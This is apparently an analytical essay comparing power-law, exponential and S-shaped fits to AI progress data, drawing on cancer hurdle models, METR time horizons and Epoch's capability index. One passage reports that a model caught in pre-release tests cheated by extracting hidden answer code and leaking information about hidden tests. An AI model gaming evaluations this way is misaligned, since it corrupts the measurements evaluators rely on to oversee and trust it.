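On a chart with two logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with a slope of n − 1, so the estimated number of hurdles is the slope plus one. The slopes that Armitage and Doll found for cancer in 1954 therefore implied between 6.0 and 7.5 changes in the cell.

Their data covered only ages 25 to 74, a threefold range, and many different curves look nearly straight over a range that short. The youngest groups would best distinguish the theories, but few people die of cancer at that age, so their death rates are less certain. For stomach cancer in women, the standard error was 18% of the death rate at ages 25 to 29 and 2% at 70 to 74.

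In 1951, J. C. Fisher and J. H. Hollomon proposed a rival theory, in which a tumour can grow only once six or seven cancer cells form a colony. Their theory predicted the same slope, but it also implied that the cancer rate should rise as the fifth or sixth power of the dose of a carcinogen. In experiments, the rate rose roughly in proportion to the dose. A chain of changes fits that result if the carcinogen speeds up only one of the changes. Armitage and Doll therefore rejected the colony theory because of the dose experiments, since the age curve could not distinguish between the two theories.

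### Two stages that look like six

Armitage and Doll (1957), in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, then undermined their own count. They were uneasy that no experiment gave direct evidence of more than two stages. In their new model, the first change makes a cell multiply slightly faster than its neighbours. Its descendants form a growing colony, and cancer begins when any one of them undergoes the second change. The rate of new cancers at age t is

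I(t) = N·p₁ · [1 − e^(−(p₂/k)·(e^(kt) − 1))]

N is the number of cells at risk, p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the two changes, and k is the growth rate of the colony. The table uses the values Armitage and Doll fitted to stomach cancer in men, with k at 0.12 a year, so the colony doubles about every six years. The last column gives the straight line that best fits those five points on logarithmic axes.

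| Age | Cancer rate, two-stage model (age 70 = 100) | Best-fitting power law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| 60 | 45.7 | 43.4 |
| 70 | 100 | 94.4 |

The line has a slope of 5.0, which would imply six hurdles under the classical method, although there are only two. If the colony did not grow, two changes would give a slope of about one. Most of the steepness comes from the growing number of cells that could undergo the second change.

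Armitage and Doll found that such curves fitted deaths from cancers of the stomach, intestines, rectum and pancreas about as well as straight lines did. They did not claim that this proved the two-stage model, since other explanations also fitted the data. They could estimate k and the product N·p₁·p₂, but not N, p₁ and p₂ separately. Making the first change ten times as likely and the second a tenth as likely barely alters the curve. The early curve of the standard hurdle model also depends only on the product of the rates, so it cannot be used to identify the hardest hurdle.

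Later cancer models kept the growing colony of pre-malignant cells. *Evaluating the Number of Stages in Development of Squamous Cell and Adenocarcinomas* reports that, in the two-stage model, the quantity corresponding to the number of stages is closely related to the promotion of these cells. Growing research effort after a first breakthrough could steepen the curve of AI capability gains in the same way.

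### A good fit to the wrong curve

A straight line can fit well even when the true curve is not a power law. Foffani, Urso and colleagues (2026), in *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, examined how this misled researchers studying ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. An influential 2014 paper had plotted the incidence of ALS against age on logarithmic axes, found a nearly straight line with a slope of about five, and proposed that ALS develops in several steps, like cancer. Some later papers stated this proposal as fact.

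Foffani and colleagues compared the power law with an exponential, which has the same number of adjustable values but is incompatible with Armitage and Doll's model. They generated perfectly exponential data for ages 27 to 57 and fitted a power law to them. The power law still accounted for 98.9% of the variation (R² = 0.989). A high R² is therefore almost no evidence for a power law unless someone has also tried other curves.

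The exponential fitted slightly better than the power law in three partly overlapping collections of ALS data, with an R² of 0.993 against 0.979 in the first. A Bayesian comparison of how probable the data are under each curve favoured the exponential by factors of 9, 44 and about 23,000. Foffani and colleagues used only ages below 60 because the rise in ALS with age slows after that. Including older people would have favoured the power law for a reason unrelated to steps.

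The same test on Armitage and Doll's cancer data favoured the power law by a factor of 26. So age curves can sometimes distinguish a power law from an exponential, but that doesn't establish the number of hurdles. The two-stage curve in the table is also slightly straighter on two logarithmic axes (R² of 0.996) than on one (0.994), so this test would classify it as a power law.

### When did the clock start?

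For cancer, the clock starts at birth. In 1957 Armitage and Doll only had to subtract two and a half years from each age at death, to allow for the time between the appearance of a cancer and the death it caused. AI progress has no agreed starting date, so a power law needs an extra value, t₀:

y = c · (t − t₀)ⁿ

Once t₀ is chosen, two measurements are enough to calculate the exponent:

n = log(y₂/y₁) / log((t₂ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀))

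METR put the 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Both figures predate METR's March 2026 correction. The table shows power laws and an exponential that pass exactly through those two points. The power laws start from the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the year of the earliest model on METR's chart, the year deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, or the year AI research began.

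| Assumed start | Exponent n | Horizon in February 2026 | Horizon at the start of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 4 | 5.8 hours | 24 hours |
| 2019 | 9 | 6.9 hours | 60 hours |
| 2012 | 21 | 7.7 hours | 110 hours |
| 1956 | 117 | 8.2 hours | 190 hours |
| Exponential | none | 8.4 hours | 220 hours |

These exponents show only that the same two measurements can give almost any exponent. Moving the start further back raises n without limit, and the power law approaches an exponential. The exponents don't measure the number of hurdles, because a time horizon is not a probability.

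A later measurement doesn't help much yet in telling the models apart. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but about 7 hours when it left out publicly available tasks. The first figure is above all five predictions, and the second is in the middle of them.

It is hard to estimate t₀ from the data along with c and n, because a later start with a smaller exponent gives nearly the same curve as an earlier start with a larger one. Only very early measurements could distinguish the two, and those come from a time when the systems could do almost nothing.

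### How METR fits its trend

METR avoids the problem by fitting an exponential, which needs no starting date. In the first of two stages, it fits the logistic curve described earlier to each AI model separately, choosing the values that make the model's successes and failures most probable. Each model usually attempts each task eight times. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts only four times as much as a task with no similar tasks.

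METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. If the line rises by b doublings a year, the doubling time is 12/b months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, the horizon doubled 5.9 times in 2.4 years, or once every 4.9 months.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the method does not force them to grow exponentially. But measuring the speed of growth by fitting a straight line to their logarithms does assume exponential growth, and testing that assumption requires fitting other curves. METR's original paper also tried linear and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted much better, with an R² of 0.98. It did not test a power law with an adjustable starting date.

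METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the correction made in March 2026. Until then, the fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier models.

Estimates for the newest models are the most sensitive because none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so few results show where those models start to fail. The estimates then depend heavily on how the models do on much easier tasks. When the note changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be trivial, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by being shallow, which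 raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length, including the Weibull curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. In METR's tests on task families left out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Giving each model its own slope, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information.

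Errors in the task lengths could matter more. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are the most likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

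Such a correction barely changes the long-run speed of growth. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be 4.9 months instead of 4.5. It has a much larger effect on whether growth has recently accelerated. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is about 3.4 months with the standard estimate and 5.5 months with the corrected one. The same period therefore looks faster or slower than the long-run trend, depending on how noisy we think the task lengths are. (These figures are rough, partly because those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 predate the March correction.)

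METR's task suites also contain few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models progressed in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, agrees with a colleague that a consistent error in estimating the length of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

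### The choice of scale

The shape of METR's curve also depends on how human time translates into difficulty for AI. METR assumes difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. If an AI's ability grows steadily on that scale, its time horizon grows exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relation with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and tested it on families of tasks left out of the fit. The curve predicted success better than a logistic curve with a common slope on all 12 scoring measures they used. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so the time horizon of a steadily improving AI will seem to jump in that range.

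Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of the standard horizons, and matched them more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability on its task suite but a worse measure of the length of task that AI can handle. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth, but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in the same way for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it doesn't, the trend could change shape even if AI progress continued at the same rate.

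### Several curves through the same points

METR publishes its data and analysis code, so other researchers can fit their own curves. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models and placed its midpoint, where growth stops speeding up, at 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is unfair to METR, as the paper acknowledges, because it measures errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted their logarithms. Errors in the longest horizons dominate that average, which METR's fit was not designed to minimise.

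An S-shaped curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the proposed midpoint with a horizon of 214 minutes, which suggests a ceiling of roughly seven hours. The standard estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon is far above that, but the estimate from private tasks is almost exactly seven hours. The simple S-curve looks doubtful, but the evidence from Opus 4.6 alone does not settle the question.

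The paper's other model multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. The paper shows mathematically that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then gradually slows, and levels off after the last midpoint. A succession of separate technologies can therefore look like one steady trend. With data up to November 2025, the two-curve model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts for dates up to about July 2026.

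The most thorough comparison of shapes is *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. It uses an item response model, a method that examiners developed to compare students and questions on a single scale. If 200 students each answer 50 questions, the model estimates an ability θ for every student, along with a difficulty b and a discrimination a for every question. Discrimination is how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones. The probability p of a correct answer follows

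log(p / (1 − p)) = a · (θ − b)

The reanalysis treats AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. The average difficulty of a task rises with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, but tasks of the same length can differ widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, so a ten-minute task could be as hard for AI as a typical 47-minute one. Human time is therefore useful for comparing difficulty across the whole range from seconds to days, but it doesn't reliably predict how hard any one task will be.

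The post then tried four curves for how ability grows with release date. The first was a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon because the ability scale is logarithmic in human time. The others were a quadratic, which accelerates, a power law, which can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve, which levels off. The newest model in the data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

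All four fitted about equally well. Their scores on a standard measure of how well they predict held-out results differed by at most about six points, which the post treats as a tie. But their forecasts were very different. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
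| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The intervals allow for uncertainty about each curve but not about which curve is right. They are also too narrow because, by the post's own account, the analysis treats the human times as exact. The analysis also included a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date, but the data gave no information about that date.

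This reanalysis applies its "power law" to ability, which is roughly the logarithm of the horizon, so it differs from the hurdle model's power law. If the horizon grew as (t − t₀)ⁿ, its logarithm would grow more and more slowly. The fitted power law instead bent upwards, and the post concludes that the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth under that model. This is weak evidence against a power law for the horizon, because the saturating curve also slows down and fitted about as well.

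Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier models badly. He expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to do best. When the author refitted all four curves to the combined data, their scores were even closer together, within about three points. The extra data also revealed a bend in the trend around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 2024, which no single smooth curve matched well. Two straight lines joined at a bend might describe the data better than any of the four curves, but the author did not try this, partly because the calculations were slow. A lasting change of speed at one date would point to a new training method more than to a long chain of hurdles.

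Kwa also disputed the post's claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The post argued that METR's figure applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, but users care about a task picked at random, which may be much harder. Kwa answered that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, and the author withdrew the post's description of METR's method. A statistician who works with METR reported that his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The level of the curve at high success rates is therefore as uncertain as its shape.

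Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of shape. According to Kwa, the AI Futures Project's model can put the first fully automated AI programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on how strongly the growth of time horizons accelerates. He says there is little data on the strength of that acceleration.

### What a fair test would need

To test the hurdle model, researchers would have to fix the starting date before anyone looked at the results. Otherwise, as the GPT-4 and GPT-5 example shows, they could get almost any exponent by changing the date. They would also have to decide in advance what the hurdles are, how to tell when each one has been cleared, and whether to measure progress against calendar time or research effort. If they listed the hurdles afterwards, they could always find enough to match the slope.

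They would also need many separate cases, like the people in a cancer register. One possibility is a large set of unrelated tasks of which AI has completed only a few per cent. A score close to 100% has to level off, regardless of what caused the earlier rise. Comparing exponential with S-shaped growth requires a measure without a ceiling, because a test's ceiling could be mistaken for a limit on AI capability. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated.

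Observing the intermediate hurdles would be more informative than measuring the final slope more precisely. While the hurdles are still hard, doubling the elapsed time should double the share of cases that have cleared at least one hurdle, quadruple the share that have cleared at least two, and multiply the share that have cleared at least three by eight. Two hurdles with fast-growing effort between them could match the final curve of a six-hurdle chain but would not produce six intermediate stages that follow this pattern.

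Researchers could also test for sequential hurdles by speeding one up. In a chain of hard steps, doubling the rate of any one step should double the early chance of success. Foffani and colleagues attribute the lasting influence of the Armitage and Doll model of cancer partly to evidence of this kind, from experiments in which mice developed cancer when they received two chemicals in one order but not in the reverse order. An AI developer could run a similar experiment on small AI models by giving them extra practice at one skill or changing the order in which they practise several.

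Finally, each model should predict results for AI systems that nobody has tested yet, and its predictions should be compared with those of other curves that have as many adjustable values. The predictions must also differ by more than the measurement error. METR's error bars often extend a factor of two in each direction, so forecasts less than about fourfold apart are hard to distinguish with a single measurement. Even for the beginning of 2028, the power law that starts in 2019 predicts 60 hours and the exponential predicts 220, a slightly less than fourfold difference.

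## Has measured AI progress started slowly and then accelerated?

Several years of measurements can show whether growth has sped up, though one new measurement rarely separates the candidate curves. For time horizons, the simplest test is the doubling time, which stays constant under exponential growth, shortens under faster-than-exponential growth, and lengthens under a power law of calendar time with a fixed start and exponent. For example, the ninth-power curve that starts in 2019 and passes through GPT-4 and GPT-5 has a doubling time of four months in March 2023 and about seven months in February 2026.

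### METR's time horizons

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the doubling time with a larger set of tasks:

| Measured from | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
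| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times are shorter when measured from later starting dates, which is the opposite of what a fixed power law predicts. But they also depend on the choice of tasks. Changing the task suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mostly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

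The next table covers six models and adds their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the edition Epoch AI used in September 2026. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The other horizons predate METR's March 2026 correction.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Epoch index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | 126.2 |
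| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes (3 to 10) | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32 to 106) | 141.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) | 155.0 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the horizon grew by about half a doubling in 14 months, and the index barely moved. Progress before GPT-4 had been faster. METR's Thomas Kwa considers any horizon from half a second to three seconds possible for GPT-2, released in 2019. Reaching GPT-4's 3.5 minutes four years later took one doubling every six to eight months. The record therefore shows a fairly steady rise, a slow year and then a much faster rise, and a trend measured from 2024 starts near the end of the slow year.

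The doubling time doesn't seem to have kept shrinking after that. The horizon grew twelvefold from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 80 days, and twelvefold again from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, doubling every 97 days. Given the wide interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time in the second period could be anywhere from 57 to 149 days. Lee warns that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artefact.

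In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time of METR's 80% time horizon at 4.2 months. That is shorter than the original estimate of seven months but about the same as METR's 131 days for the period since 2023, so it gives no sign that doubling times are still getting shorter.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

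The way METR assigned tasks to engineers could still bias the estimated doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

### Why the series becomes unreliable at 16 hours

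The best models now fail so few of METR's tasks that their time horizons depend on a handful of results. If a model completes six of the ten longest tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and a success curve that depends on those ten tasks could cross 50% at almost any task length.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% horizon is shorter, so it reaches this limit later. For Mythos Preview it was about four hours, and METR has many more tasks of that length.

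OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem because METR (2026) caught it cheating in pre-release tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

METR produced three estimates for this model because an evaluator can count attempts that involve cheating as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. Suppose a model honestly completes four of ten tasks, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if those attempts are left out. On long tasks, where the success curve is shallow, such differences can change the estimated horizon severalfold. Failing to detect some of the cheating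 adds further error.

METR responded to the ceiling with a new set of tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported results for public models on work relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, wrote in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

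The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lower ability on these tasks is compatible with fast growth from a low starting point.

### One break or steady acceleration?

Progress on Epoch AI's index, which covers more benchmarks than METR's suite, also sped up in 2024. Epoch estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8. In the same analysis, Epoch found a smaller speedup of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

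The size of the increase depends partly on the earlier period it is compared with, which includes the slow year after GPT-4. Epoch's data go back to December 2021, but Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If early progress was faster than those scores suggest, the change in 2024 was partly a recovery.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a straight line, a broken line, a power law and a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, tested how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. It did this for the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a mathematics index and a set of programming tasks called WeirdML.

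For the first three measures combined, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for most models and one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On any single measure, however, several steadily accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the comparison did not settle whether progress sped up at a single break or steadily.

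More recent data favour a break in the trend over steady acceleration. Epoch's September 2026 update found that the best score had risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The index rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Steady acceleration would have made the second half of that period noticeably faster than the first. OpenAI's version of the index has risen slightly faster, at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

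A straight line on this index does not show that capability grows by equal amounts, because the units come from a statistical model. Epoch assumes that the chance of passing a test follows a logistic curve in ability, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The essay *General capability* compares the result to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not represent the same gain as the step from 85 to 100. A different scale would rank the models in the same order but could make the same progress appear to speed up or slow down.

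This matters less for a sudden break than for a gradual curve. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line, but it can't remove an abrupt change of speed at a particular date, whereas a change in the benchmarks could. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks now feed into the index. *General capability* points out that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, so a change in what people test could look like a change in the speed of progress.

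Comparing the index with time horizons gives it more concrete units. Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every seven and a half months at 8 points a year and every four months at 15 points a year. Both rates are close to what researchers have measured directly, so the two measures agree on the general pattern.

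A second acceleration may have occurred at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026 that its models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason and attributed most of the change to AI assistance in research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

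The case for acceleration is weaker without the unreleased models included in the estimate. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of speed, but thinks the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the published report. METR also cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

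Catching up with competitors appears to explain only a small part of Anthropic's speedup on Epoch's index, though Naam argues that it explains much of it. The score of Anthropic's best public model rose 15.6 points between late September 2025 and early June 2026. Anthropic began that period about three points behind the leader and ended it in front, so catching up accounts for roughly a fifth of the gain.

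### Scores between 0 and 100%

The steepest rises have been on individual benchmarks. Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and the June 2026 version had 43, after Epoch dealt with errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct answer gets no credit when the answer key is wrong, so some of the improvement may come from the corrections. Most of it must still be real, since corrections alone could hardly raise a model's score from 5% to nearly 100%.

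Even so, the steepness says little about acceleration. A score with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100% looks flat, then steep, then flat again when the underlying ability improves at a constant rate. To see this, suppose a model's odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by the same factor every month. To get from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, they must grow by 61% a month. The score would then follow this path:

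| Months after launch | Score |
| --- | --- |
| −6 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 14 | 97.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

The score rises by less than five points in the six months before launch and by 33 points between months four and seven, although the rate of improvement has not changed.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, has real scores to compare with this pattern. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. (Astra also scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing context, but only the lower figure is comparable with the others.)

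Scores rose by 30 percentage points in four months and then by 32 points in six weeks. The odds roughly tripled each month in both periods, so progress seems to have sped up only when measured in percentage points. Three scores from different developers' models can't establish a steady trend, but they fit one, and they give no evidence of acceleration within those six months.

Benchmark selection makes this shape even more common. METR's Kwa says that most benchmark developers, METR included, choose tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. This almost guarantees a low score at launch and a steep rise soon after. Suppose thousands of abilities improve at the same steady rate but start improving at different times. Each year, developers would choose the abilities that were about to start improving, so their charts would show a slow start and a steep rise even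 if AI as a whole never accelerated.

Joining the benchmarks together would not solve the problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone studying speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. METR's suite avoids some of this by combining tasks that take people a second with tasks that take many hours, so models from 2019 and 2026 can both score somewhere between zero and perfect.

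### Measures that show less acceleration

WeirdML was the only measure in Epoch's April report on which progress did not accelerate, as a single straight line fitted the data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which Epoch suggests is unlike the conditions that recent training has focused on. The result is weak evidence either way because the data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models appeared.

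Agents' performance on real work inside AI companies provides a more important comparison. OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths, and Google has published a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests, and that agents at Google do so on tasks of about 9 minutes. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap is unsurprising because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast.

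Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's summary in *Research acceleration* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both descriptions can be right. If we draw a logistic curve of the kind METR uses through the two success rates for each month, placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the task length at which agents succeed 40% of the time rises from about 1.3 hours in March to 4.1 hours in October, doubling every four months. But the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

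This is because the curve became shallower, as agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curves far below two hours, though the October figure happens to match Naam's estimate. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the figures understate progress.

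Success also varied with the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The average success rate can therefore rise either because agents improve or because researchers assign them more of the work they are good at.

### What changed in 2024?

Epoch links the break to reasoning models but does not claim to have isolated the cause. Within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models produce long chains of reasoning, and used more computing power on each answer. Any of these changes could have raised the scores, and they probably made one another more effective, since reinforcement learning taught many models to use long chains of reasoning well.

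Two patterns support the idea that reinforcement learning contributed to the acceleration. The measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and provide the reward. AI is further behind on METR's judgment tasks, where no such check exists. But developers also put the most effort into mathematics and programming, so these fields might have improved fastest under any training method.

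The timing fits less well, because Epoch estimates that the break came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. A sudden jump in September could explain the gap. Fitting two connected lines to a jump tends to place the bend too early, because the second line has to start rising before the jump to reach the higher scores after it.

However, models without reasoning also sped up. Their best score on Epoch's index rose only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose 10 points in under 11 months, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch's average of 6 points a year for these models doesn't show this change. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, but the change suggests that reasoning was not the only cause of faster progress. Better data, more training compute or a recovery from the slow year could all have contributed.

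Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could increase that compute much faster than their total spending. They can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of the total. If this growth in compute was the main cause of the faster pace, progress should slow down again at that point, unless something else replaces it. Epoch's index showed no slowdown up to June 2026.

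The break could also have come from clearing several hurdles together. Training a model to reason may have required a sufficiently capable base model, problems with checkable answers and enough computing power for long attempts, with little benefit until all three were in place. Such research-level hurdles would explain why the method arrived suddenly, but not why progress stayed faster for at least 20 months afterwards. That would require a separate cause, such as growing investment in the new method.

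If the hurdle was instead at the training level, with models lacking one general skill that many tasks required, acquiring that skill should have raised scores on all those tasks at about the same time, whether or not developers had trained for them. WeirdML's steady trend is slight evidence against such a hurdle. For a better test, researchers could take a model from before September 2024, supply the supposedly missing skill through training or outside help, and see whether its scores jump on tasks that the training never covered.
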